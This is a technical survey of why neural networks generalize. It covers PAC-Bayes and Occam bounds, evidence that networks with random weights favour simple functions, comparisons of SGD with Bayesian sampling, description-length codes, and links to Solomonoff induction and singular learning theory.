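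In an Alignment Forum post, LawrenceC (2026) calls the 2019 results a "devastating blow" to this kind of theory and says that later attempts at one-sided bounds have had little practical success. This assessment is fair for norm-based bounds on unmodified networks but too strong for compressed networks, where valid, nonvacuous bounds exist.

### Limits on what any bound can do

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Michael Gastpar and colleagues prove that in the overparametrized setting, no bound that depends only on the training set and the learned model can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data.

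Suppose a network fits its training set perfectly. Its predictions might match the rule that produced the labels, so that its true error is 0, or the labels might be coin flips that it has memorized, so that its true error is 50%. We may be unable to tell these cases apart from the network and the training set alone, so a valid bound based only on these has to allow for the worse case. Gastpar and colleagues also consider bounds that take the learning algorithm into account. They find that if the algorithm learns some sources of data well, no bound for it can be tight on all sources.

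The theorem applies to the Occam bound, because the bound is a function of the training set and the model. This does not contradict the published values, since nobody claims that they are tight for every algorithm and source. The Occam bound can be fairly tight for a model with a short description, because such a model almost never fits random labels. It is loose for a model that generalizes but has a long description, like the linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. Explaining why such a model generalizes requires further assumptions about the data or the training algorithm.

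Roi Livni and Shay Moran published the other theorem in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020). It concerns learning a threshold on a line, where all points on one side are labelled +1 and all points on the other side −1. This is one of the easiest problems in learning theory, and a few hundred examples are enough to learn it accurately. Yet for any algorithm that learns thresholds and any prior fixed in advance, there is a data distribution for which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large.

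The theorem assumes that the line has unlimited precision, so a source can always concentrate its points where the prior puts almost no weight. But computers store numbers with limited precision. If there are $2^{32}$ possible thresholds, the KL divergence from a uniform prior is at most 22.2 nats, and the bound for an error-free threshold on 1,000 examples is about 2.5%. The theorem therefore does not affect the bounds computed for networks. It does show that a problem can be easy to learn for reasons that a PAC-Bayes bound doesn't capture, so a vacuous PAC-Bayes bound is not evidence that learning will fail.

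### What the bounds leave unexplained

In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025), Antoine Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that the best guarantee a PAC-Bayes bound can give depends only on how the prior distributes its weight among predictors with different risks. A good guarantee is possible only if the prior already gives enough weight to predictors that perform well. For example, if a model makes no mistakes on 60,000 examples, the Occam bound can certify an error of at most 10% only if the prior gives that model a weight of at least about $e^{-6{,}300}$. A model that had memorized 60,000 random labels from ten classes would typically have a much smaller weight, about $e^{-138{,}000}$.

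The bound reduces the question of why networks generalize to two others that it leaves open: why good predictors for photographs or text have relatively large weight under a prior chosen without looking at the data, and why training finds one of them. The guarantee would be the same if someone had found the network by luck.

The compression experiments can't settle the question about training either, because Lotfi and colleagues made the descriptions short on purpose. Their results show that short descriptions of fairly good classifiers exist, and that gradient descent can find them when the search is restricted to a random subspace, a restriction that ordinary training doesn't have. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier shows that a model can generalize without a short description, since its weights store the noise from every training example. The classifier generalizes because it is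 close to a simple rule on almost all new inputs, and the bounds don't measure that closeness.

The bounds can still help rule out a proposed cause. Some researchers think the random noise in SGD is essential to good generalization. Lotfi and colleagues tested this by replacing SGD with gradient descent on the full dataset, which doesn't have this noise. On MNIST, the best error bound was 11.2% with full-batch training and 11.6% with SGD. The noise is therefore not necessary for an error of 11.2% or less on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the full-batch and SGD bounds were 75.3% and 74.7% for a ResNet-18, and 61.4% and 58.2% for a smaller convolutional network. These bounds are too loose to show whether SGD's noise lowers the error of a good network from, say, 10% to 8%.

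## Is there separate evidence that networks prefer simple functions?

The compression experiments provide little evidence about which functions ordinary networks tend to compute. Other researchers have studied this directly, first in networks with random weights and then in normally trained networks.

### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Some functions come from far more settings than others. If we draw the weights at random, the probability $P(f)$ of getting a function $f$ is the share of weight space that produces $f$.

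Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured these shares for a very small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each, and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 bits, and the network can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) such lists. The researchers drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

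If all functions were equally likely, 10 billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, a few functions appeared again and again. The $r$-th most common function had a probability of about

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}},$$

which is 1.1% for the most common one. If the formula holds for all functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although 10 billion draws can confirm only the first ten or so.

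They measured complexity with a version of Lempel-Ziv compression, which counts new patterns as it reads through the 128 bits. All the common functions had low complexity. The result hardly changed when they drew the weights from other distributions.

There is a general reason to expect this. We can describe a function by first describing the parameter-function map and then giving the function's codeword in a code based on $P$, which takes about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. A common function must therefore have a short description, apart from a constant for the map. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version of this result with an approximate complexity $\tilde K$ and constants $a$ and $b$ that depend only on the map:

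$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that any function is common, even a simple one. A network that produced all $2^{128}$ functions equally often would satisfy it too. For functions of only 128 bits, the constant could also be larger than the complexity. The evidence for the bias therefore comes mainly from the experiment.

### A bound that uses the network's own prior

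The distribution $P(f)$ does not depend on the training labels, so it can serve as the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound. The bound avoids the slack from symmetries because $P(f)$ adds up the probability of all weight settings that compute the same function.

Let $U$ be the set of functions that fit all $m$ training labels, and let $P(U)$ be the probability that a network with random weights computes one of them. The posterior $Q^*$ keeps only the functions in $U$ and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Each of them becomes more probable by the same factor, $1/P(U)$, so the KL divergence is exactly $\ln(1/P(U))$. The training error is zero, and the kl form of the theorem becomes

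$$-\ln\big(1-R(Q^*)\big) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

For realistic training sets, $P(U)$ is far too small to measure by sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it with a Gaussian process. When a network's weights are random, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution as its layers become infinitely wide, so the probability of a given list of labels can be approximated numerically. They calculated bounds for 10,000 training images from each of three datasets, merging the ten classes into two.

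| Dataset | Network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| FashionMNIST | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The best MNIST figure is lower than the 16.1% that Dziugaite and Roy reached on the same two-class task with 55,000 images. Working backwards from that best figure gives $\ln(1/P(U))$ of roughly 1,430 nats, so a random convolutional network would label all 10,000 digits correctly with a probability of about $10^{-620}$, compared with $10^{-3010}$ for coin flips. For the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 7,280 nats, compared with 6,931 for coin flips. Its bound is vacuous because the estimated prior makes the true labels less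 likely than coin flips do.

The bounds also rose along with the test errors when the researchers replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones.

These figures are estimates, and they aren't guarantees for the trained networks. The theorem covers networks drawn at random from those that fit the data, so applying it to SGD requires assuming that SGD finds each of these networks with roughly the same probability as a random draw. The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, and the researchers could check it directly only on sets of about ten images, where it agreed closely with real networks. The numerical method for $P(U)$ also seems to overestimate probabilities, which would make the bounds too low. On 1,000 inputs, its log-probability differed from another method's by less than about 10%. Correcting an error of that size would raise the 13.4% bound to about 14.6%.

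The bounds also depend on the variance of the random weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the variance of the weights after SGD training and found it was about ten times smaller than the one they had used. With the measured variance, every bound was above 50%. They suggest that SGD may favour better solutions than random sampling would, in which case the prior is only part of the explanation.

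### Does SGD find the same functions as random sampling?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the assumption about SGD in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained the same network between 10,000 and a million times from new random weights, stopping each run as soon as the network fitted all the training data. They recorded how it labelled a fixed test set, usually of 100 examples, and treated each distinct list of test labels as a separate function. They compared how often training produced each function with its Bayesian posterior probability, which is the chance of getting that function by drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. These probabilities again came from a Gaussian process.

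The main example is a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 MNIST images to separate odd digits from even ones. There are about $10^{30}$ possible functions, or ways to label the 100 test images, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and Bayesian sampling. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. For the most common functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling. The two probabilities also correlated strongly for convolutional networks on images of clothing, and reasonably well for a recurrent network on film reviews and a small network on radar data.

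The figure of $10^{30}$ makes this agreement look more surprising than it is. Both methods get about 98 of the 100 images right, so their functions differ only in which few images they get wrong. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole list of labels is close to the product of the probabilities for single images. The two methods therefore give functions similar probabilities if they have similar error rates on the same few difficult images. The agreement still supports the claim that SGD behaves much like random sampling on easy tasks, but comparing these probabilities is a much weaker test than comparing $10^{30}$ independent quantities.

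Their explanation is geometric. When a function occupies a large share of weight space, training should also reach it from a large share of starting points. If the shares differ by many orders of magnitude, the details of the optimizer can change the probability of reaching each function without changing which functions are most likely.

That reasoning fails when the differences are smaller. In one experiment, Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and used a test set of 50 images. Training with the optimizer gave an average error of 13.4%, more than double the 5.8% from Bayesian sampling. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the training runs.

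The optimizer's settings also matter on clean data. With the Adam optimizer and a cross-entropy loss, the MNIST error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Quadrupling the learning rate lowered the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. With a squared-error loss, larger batches did better. Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order because all of these errors are far below the 50% error of guessing, but the difference between 1% and 3% might still matter to someone choosing between two networks.

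### Finding good networks by random search

Networks can also generalize without gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues sampled networks with random weights and kept those that fitted the training data. These networks also did well on the test data. As the title suggests, the researchers attribute this to the loss landscape, the shape of the training loss as a function of the weights.

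*Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that the preference for simple functions comes from the architecture. The result holds with squared error instead of cross-entropy loss, but not with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions. Some networks fit the training data and generalize badly, but they take up so little of the weight space that random sampling rarely finds them.

Random search works only for very small training sets. If a random network fits 10,000 digits with a probability of about $10^{-620}$, nobody will ever find one by drawing weights at random. The experiment therefore shows that gradient descent is not necessary for generalization in small problems. For large problems, researchers have to use approximations to infer whether the networks SGD finds resemble those that random sampling would find.

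### Weakening the built-in bias

None of these experiments varies the strength of the simplicity bias while keeping the type of network the same, so some other property of the networks might explain why they generalize well. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) varies this bias in networks that use tanh units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLUs. When these networks have large random initial weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the networks compute more complex functions.

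They trained networks with ten hidden layers on the same seven-input problem, drawing the initial weights with a standard deviation $\sigma_w$ of either 1 or 8. After fitting 64 of the 128 possible inputs, the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ did much better on the other 64 than those with $\sigma_w = 8$ when the target function was simple. The advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on the most complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing.

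The networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ still have a strong simplicity bias. Their simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. This isn't enough to make simple functions likely as a group, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each function has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability, which is close to what the researchers measured for $\sigma_w = 1$. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the total grows as $2^{0.2K}$, so the total at complexity 100 is about 1,000 times the total at complexity 50.

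The training data then select among these functions. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random training examples with a probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. For an error of 10% and 64 examples, that is about 0.1%. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this factor by the prior to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be:

$$P(K\mid S) \propto P(K)\,\big(1-\epsilon(K)\big)^m,$$

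where $S$ is the training set and $\epsilon(K)$ is the average error of the five best functions they found at complexity $K$. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks, for both values of $\sigma_w$ and for several targets and training-set sizes.

This is the strongest evidence that the bias helps cause generalization, because the researchers changed the bias and the test error changed as the calculation predicted. It also shows that the bias helps only if the data have a simple structure. All learners have the same error on inputs outside the training set when that error is averaged over all possible target functions.

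However, the researchers trained their networks with a variant of SGD that puts more emphasis on examples a network has recently got wrong, because plain SGD often failed to fit these Boolean functions.

Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern on real images. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images had higher test errors when $\sigma_w$ was larger. But they couldn't calculate the factor for fitting the data here, so larger initial weights might have raised the error partly by changing how training proceeds. They claim only to explain why large networks generalize at all. They think SGD adds useful biases of its own, probably by learning features, and that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from such biases.

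### What counts as simple

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so the evidence depends on the substitutes researchers use. For the Boolean functions, Lempel-Ziv compression is a reasonable choice, but its result depends on the order of the 128 inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results with other measures, including the length of a function's shortest logical expression, though the measures did not always agree.

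For images, both groups used the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of images for which some slight alteration changes the network's label. It measures how close the images lie to the boundaries between classes, so it reflects smoothness more than description length.

A function can have low Kolmogorov complexity and still be very sensitive to changes in its input. For example, a one-line program can compute the parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. But changing any single input always changes the output, so a measure based on sensitivity ranks parity among the most complex functions. The image experiments therefore support a preference for smooth functions, but they do not show that the probability of a function on images follows its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the measure used in the theoretical argument.

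### Untrained language models

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, tested language models for a simplicity bias. They defined a small language of arithmetic expressions that generate number sequences, and measured a sequence's complexity by the size of the shortest expression that produces it. GPT-3 assigned exponentially higher probability to sequences with short expressions, and this bias was stronger in larger versions of the model.

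Like GPT-3, GPT models with random weights favoured continuations that made the whole sequence simple. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from the many regular sequences in its training text, but the untrained models could not. The result extends the evidence from small classifiers to transformers. However, it concerns short sequences of numbers, and a model could show this preference just by tending to repeat itself, which would be very different from preferring the kinds of regularity that make language predictable.

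Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of data, such as records of flight delays, into small images and trained convolutional networks on them. The compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues were nonvacuous for these networks, although the data had no spatial structure for the convolutions to use. This suggests that a convolutional network's bias is useful for more than photographs. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from random weights, because it again relies on a code that the researchers chose.

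### Compressing the labels

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares two main ways of using a network to send a dataset's labels, in as few bits as possible, to a receiver who already has the images.

The length of the variational code that Hinton and van Camp used is the KL divergence plus the bits needed to encode the labels. The prequential code encodes the first few labels with a uniform code and retrains the network after each block of labels instead of after every label.

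| Code | MNIST labels (kilobits) | MNIST test error | CIFAR-10 labels (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 90% | 166 | 90% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 1.8% | 89.0 | 33.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 0.5% | 45.3 | 6.7% |

(The text of the paper gives slightly worse variational results: 24.1 kilobits and a 4.5% error on MNIST, and a 38.4% error on CIFAR-10.)

The prequential code is about a fifth as long as the variational code on MNIST and about half as long on CIFAR-10, even though variational training directly minimizes the length of the variational code. For comparison, Lotfi and colleagues used about 70 kilobits for CIFAR-10 to encode their compressed network and the labels given that network.

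Blier and Ollivier suggest three possible reasons for the gap. The optimizer may fail to find the best posterior, independent Gaussians may approximate the true Bayesian posterior poorly, or even the exact Bayesian code may be longer than the prequential one. They doubt that the prior is the main problem, because several priors gave similar results. If the second reason is right, it probably also explains why the PAC-Bayes bounds of 2017 are loose, since they use independent Gaussians too. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that asymptotically optimal variational codes exist for one type of transformer, though not that training would find them. The inefficiency therefore does not seem to be inherent in variational codes.

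For an MNIST network trained on random labels, the variational code converged to the length of the uniform code, and the weights contained no information. Dziugaite and Roy's optimizer, also given random labels, had failed to return to the prior.

The prequential result shows that a network with many weights can still provide a short description of its training labels. But it can't explain why the network generalizes. The code is short only if a network trained on the first part of the data predicts the next part well, and it would be equally short if the network did so for some unknown reason.

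These code lengths don't work in the Occam bound either, because the receiver needs the training images to reconstruct the network, and a prior must not depend on the sample. Otherwise the rule "answer 1 on the training images and 0 on everything else" would have a short description, and it could fit a training set of 1s perfectly while failing on every new 1.

The code length also depends on how the network is trained. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes prequential coding as measuring the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. On CIFAR-10, adding data augmentation and batch normalization to the same type of network shortened the code noticeably. Large networks can also do badly at first. The best network needed 5,000 images before its total code was shorter than the uniform code, although it was already predicting new labels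 better than chance after 1,000. The code length, like the prequential estimate for the Pythia models, therefore measures the combined effect of the architecture, the optimizer and the data. It can't separate a built-in preference for simple functions from what training adds.

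## Do the bounds support an Occam-style Bayesian picture of learning?

Some researchers combine the bounds with the evidence of a simplicity bias to argue that trained networks predict much as Solomonoff induction would. They reason that a network's architecture and initial weights act as a prior that favours functions with short descriptions, and that training approximates conditioning that prior on the data.

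Solomonoff induction is an idealized predictor used in theories of rational agents. It starts with the Solomonoff prior over programs, updates their weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive, and averages their predictions. If a program of $K$ bits generates the data, the predictor's total expected log loss is at most about $K$ bits more than if it had known the program from the start, however long the sequence. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, but a network that came close to it would be an excellent learner.

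A PAC-Bayes or Occam bound proves only that a particular model or posterior has low risk on new data from the same source. A tight bound looks like evidence for the Occam-style Bayesian picture because these bounds also involve priors, posteriors and code lengths.

### What a short code establishes

The best argument for the Bayesian picture is that a code fixed in advance can almost never shorten a list of random labels. Lotfi and colleagues' code shortened the real CIFAR-10 labels by about 96,000 bits, even after counting the bits needed to describe the network. This saving multiplies the odds of the hypothesis implied by the code, relative to the hypothesis that the labels are random, by about $2^{96{,}000}$.

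A code based on convolutional networks can shorten only a tiny fraction of possible labellings, and the labels people give to photographs are among them. This is a substantive fact about the network and the data together. The bounds therefore support a modest version of the claim about priors, that some prior built around these networks suits real images far better than a uniform prior over labellings does.

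### When minimizing a bound is Bayesian inference

With log loss and a suitable trade-off between fit and complexity, the posterior that minimizes Catoni's bound is the one given by Bayes' rule. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, show that this also links the bound to the marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian measure of how well a model class fits the data. For a given prior $P$, the quantity to minimize is

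$$n\hat R(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

Suppose a network with weights $\theta$ gives label $y$ the probability $p(y\mid x,\theta)$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The total loss on the sample is then $-\ln p(Y\mid X,\theta)$, where $X$ and $Y$ are all the inputs and labels. The marginal likelihood is the average probability of the labels under the prior,

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\big[p(Y\mid X,\theta)\big],$$

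and Bayes' rule gives the posterior $B(\theta) = P(\theta)\,p(Y\mid X,\theta)/Z$. Substituting these into the first expression gives

$$n\hat R(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = -\ln Z + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,B).$$

The last term is never negative and is zero only when $Q = B$, so the minimum is $-\ln Z$. Among several priors or model classes, the one with the lowest bound is therefore the one with the highest marginal likelihood.

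Bayesian statisticians choose between models by marginal likelihood. A flexible model class spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it gives less to each one. This effect is called the Bayesian Occam's razor. Germain and colleagues justify choosing models by marginal likelihood without assuming that the prior is true. They assume only i.i.d. data and a bounded loss.

Other PAC-Bayes bounds balance fit and complexity differently. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that McAllester's bound has the KL divergence inside a square root. With 10,000 examples and a KL divergence of 1,000 nats, the divergence adds 0.1 nats per example to $-\frac{1}{n}\ln Z$, whereas McAllester's penalty is about 0.23 for a loss between 0 and 1.

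The drawback of matching Bayes' rule exactly is that the bound does not converge to the true loss as the sample grows, as *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) also notes. In one version, Germain and colleagues have to add half the square of the loss's range, whatever the sample size. If the model never gives a label a probability below 1%, this added term is 10.6 nats, while guessing evenly between two labels gives a loss of only 0.69 nats. Catoni's version is tighter but also stays above the true loss.

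Multiplying the loss by $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$ makes the bound converge, but the posterior that minimizes the bound is then proportional to $P(\theta)\,p(Y\mid X,\theta)^{1/\sqrt n}$. With 10,000 examples, each example's log-likelihood gets a hundredth of the weight it would have under Bayes' rule.

### What a good bound leaves open

A PAC-Bayes bound is valid for any prior fixed in advance, so a low bound does not show that the network learned with that prior. Dziugaite and Roy's Gaussian prior and Lotfi and colleagues' subspace code both gave nonvacuous bounds on MNIST. An equal mixture of the two would be a third prior, and its penalty for any model would be at most $\ln 2$ nats above the smaller of the two original penalties. That difference is negligible when the KL divergence is in the thousands, so we can't tell from the bounds which of the three priors, if any, describes the learner.

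The function-space bounds of Valle Pérez and colleagues come closer to supporting the Bayesian picture, because a low value is evidence about the network's own bias. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) attributes the success of such bounds to the marginal likelihood, which measures how well the prior matches the data. But applying these bounds to SGD requires assuming that training resembles Bayesian conditioning, so they can't be evidence that it does.

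Most of the other posteriors in this literature come from optimization. In the identity above, the objective at an optimized posterior $Q$ exceeds its minimum by $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,B)$, the divergence of $Q$ from the Bayesian posterior $B$. Nobody can calculate $Z$ exactly for a large network, so we know only the sum of the minimum and this divergence, and can't tell how far $Q$ is from $B$. An Occam bound applies to a single model, which need not come from anything like Bayesian conditioning.

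Gradient descent and Bayesian conditioning can also give very different results. Suppose the label is the parity of some unknown subset of 50 input bits. There are $2^{50}$ possible subsets, so the rule takes only 50 bits to specify. Each wrong subset predicts a random example's label correctly half the time, so a Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on every subset will almost certainly have ruled out all the wrong ones after 70 examples. Gradient descent on a standard network usually fails at this task despite the rule's simplicity, because a partly correct subset predicts no better than chance and so gives the search no direction.

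Compressed size is only an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, and it can be very loose. If a short pseudorandom program had generated a network's weights, the compressed file would be long even though the network's Kolmogorov complexity was low. When two networks have similar compressed sizes, using a different compression scheme can also change which one has the smaller compressed size.

The i.i.d. condition matters most for the comparison with Solomonoff induction. A classifier trained on outdoor photographs of animals could identify cows with a short rule based on their shape or an equally short one based on the grass around them. If both rules fit the photographs equally well, they get the same bound, but only the shape rule works indoors. A bound for outdoor photographs therefore gives no reason to expect that training found the shape rule.

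### When Bayes' rule does worse than the bound

Bayesian learning can be poor at minimizing errors when none of the available models describes the data correctly, a situation statisticians call misspecification. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) constructs a case in which Bayesian learning remains suboptimal however much data it gets. The same happens to the minimum description length (MDL) method, which picks the classifier that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the classifier and its errors on the training labels.

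Applying Bayes' rule to classifiers requires turning each into a probability model, usually by assuming that it errs at a constant rate regardless of the input. In the construction, one good classifier errs on 20% of examples. Infinitely many others each err on, say, 35%, but all their errors fall on the "hard" examples, which make up 70% of the data. Each of these classifiers is right on half of the hard examples, independently of the others.

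A sample of 100,000 examples contains about 70,000 hard ones. Among the first $2^{70{,}000}$ or so bad classifiers, one will probably get all the hard examples right by luck, and naming it takes about 70,000 bits. The good classifier takes only a few bits to name, but listing its 20,000 errors takes about 72,200 bits. MDL therefore picks the lucky classifier, which errs on 35% of new examples. Both totals grow in proportion to the sample size, so more data doesn't help.

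Averaging over the full Bayesian posterior doesn't help either. If the bad classifiers are wrong on slightly more than half of the hard examples, their weighted vote is wrong on those examples. This can happen even if the good classifier has almost all of the prior weight.

Minimizing the Occam bound with the same prior does find the good classifier. If its prior weight is 10% and $\delta$ is 1 in 100,000, its bound is 20.8%, compared with 49.3% for the lucky one. MDL gives equal weight to bits that name the classifier and bits that list its errors. In the Occam bound, the 70,000 bits that name the lucky classifier add 49 percentage points, while the good classifier's errors add only 20.

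This is consistent with the result of Germain and colleagues, which concerns log loss. The Bayesian predictor's log loss is at most about 0.72 bits per label, which is also the log loss of the good classifier with a 20% error rate. But when the assumption about noise is wrong, a low log loss doesn't guarantee the fewest errors.

Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, work out how bad the damage can get. They study the posterior that minimizes

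$$m\,H\big(\hat R(Q)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P),$$

where $m$ is the number of examples, $H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ is the number of bits per label needed to record errors at rate $q$, and the KL divergence is also in bits. With $\lambda = 1$, the minimizer is the Bayesian posterior for the error rate that makes the labels most probable. If a predictor with error $L^*$ is available at a bounded KL cost, the worst possible error in the limit of infinite data is $1 - 2^{-H(L^*)}$.

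| Best available error | Reachable in the 2004 construction | Exact worst case for $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 23.4% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 36.1% | 39.4% |

Any fixed $\lambda$ leaves some excess error in the worst case. Removing it requires $\lambda$ to grow with the sample size, ideally at a rate close to $\sqrt m$. The bounds of Germain and colleagues converge only after a similar change. In both settings, the posterior with the better guarantee gives each example less weight than Bayes' rule does. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro can also interpret a larger $\lambda$ as a prior on the error rate that changes with the sample size, but a Bayesian prior is not supposed to depend on the sample size. Their worst-case examples also apply to the full Bayesian posterior, though they leave open whether that posterior could do even worse than the table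 shows.

These worst cases may not resemble neural networks. The 2004 construction requires a class of infinite VC dimension and a prior whose weights fall slowly, roughly as $1/k$ for the $k$-th classifier. The excess error shrinks if the weights fall faster. Grünwald and Langford also acknowledge that their classifiers output only a label, whereas a neural network's confidence can vary between inputs. They suspect that networks can fail in similar ways, but do not prove it.

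Solomonoff induction avoids the problem if a computable process generates the data, because its mixture includes that process. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent the process, so even perfect Bayesian conditioning would not be enough to give it Solomonoff induction's performance.

### Building a universal code into a Transformer

Two recent projects try to connect neural networks to Kolmogorov complexity directly. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Peter Shaw and colleagues design codes for Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A code of this kind first describes the model $h$ and then the labels given the model. The aim is a code whose shortest total length satisfies

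$$\min_h\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log_2\frac{1}{p(Y\mid X,h)}\right] \le \min_f\left[K(f) + \log_2\frac{1}{p(Y\mid X,f)}\right] + \text{constant},$$

where $f$ ranges over all computable models and the constant does not depend on the data. Up to that constant, no other code of this type can do better on any dataset.

A finite Transformer can't run every program, so Shaw and colleagues prove a version that approaches this limit as the Transformer grows. They set most of the weights so that the network simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. Trainable prompt tokens hold the program. The number of layers grows with the program's running time, and the context length grows with the memory it uses. Giving each program a prior probability of 2 to the power of minus its length then produces the required code.

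This prior gives zero weight to every network that is not a simulated Turing machine, so it is impractical for training. Shaw and colleagues therefore constructed a differentiable objective, using a mixture of Gaussians that adapts to the weights, and proved that it can have the same kind of guarantee. They tested it on an algorithmic task for which they had built a solution by hand. The objective favoured this solution, which had low complexity and generalized well, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find solutions like it.

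The theorem shows that a Transformer can be designed to have a prior much like Solomonoff's, but not that ordinary Transformers have one. In the experiment, the optimizers missed the simplest good solution even when the objective explicitly rewarded simplicity, which counts against assuming that training will find it. The constant is also a limitation, because it includes the bits needed to describe the simulated machine and could exceed the length of a small model.

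### From volumes of weights to Solomonoff induction

The other project starts from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. The AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to include deep neural networks. Classical Bayesian approximations assume that changing any weight changes the model's predictions. In a neural network, many weight changes leave the predictions the same, and the theory measures how much this helps.

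Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the share of the prior's volume in which the loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. For small $\epsilon$, $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^r$, where $r$ is the learning coefficient. If the excess loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region where it is at most $\epsilon$ is a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $r = 1$. If the excess loss is $w_1^2$, the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt\epsilon$, so $r = 1/2$. The coefficient $r$ is half the number of weights if every weight matters, and it can be much lower if many don't.

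Setting $\epsilon$ to about $1/n$ gives the approximation

$$-\ln Z \approx n \times (\text{best loss}) + r\ln n.$$

The left-hand side also appears in the derivation by Germain and colleagues. With a million weights that all matter and a million examples, the second term is about 6.9 million nats. With the same number of weights and examples but a learning coefficient of 1,000, it is only about 13,800 nats. A Bayesian network with many more weights than examples can therefore have a small complexity penalty.

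The approximation is exact only in the limit of infinite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data the error may be very large, perhaps exponential in the number of weights.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, uses a related volume to derive a bound in the style of Solomonoff induction. (AIT is algorithmic information theory, the study of Kolmogorov complexity.) The learner starts with a uniform prior over a box of weights and predicts a sequence of $N$ binary labels, updating by Bayes' rule after each one. Let $w^*$ be any setting of the weights. Let $C_\epsilon$ be $\log_2$ of the box's volume divided by the volume of settings whose log-probabilities match those of $w^*$ to within $\epsilon$ bits on every possible input. Then

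$$\text{learner's total expected loss} \le \text{total expected loss of } w^* + C_\epsilon + N\epsilon.$$

The proof starts from the learner's total loss on a sequence, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability of all the labels, averaged over the prior. Dropping the terms for settings that do not match $w^*$ can only lower this average. Each remaining setting has a total loss at most $N\epsilon$ bits above that of $w^*$, and together these settings make up a fraction $2^{-C_\epsilon}$ of the box.

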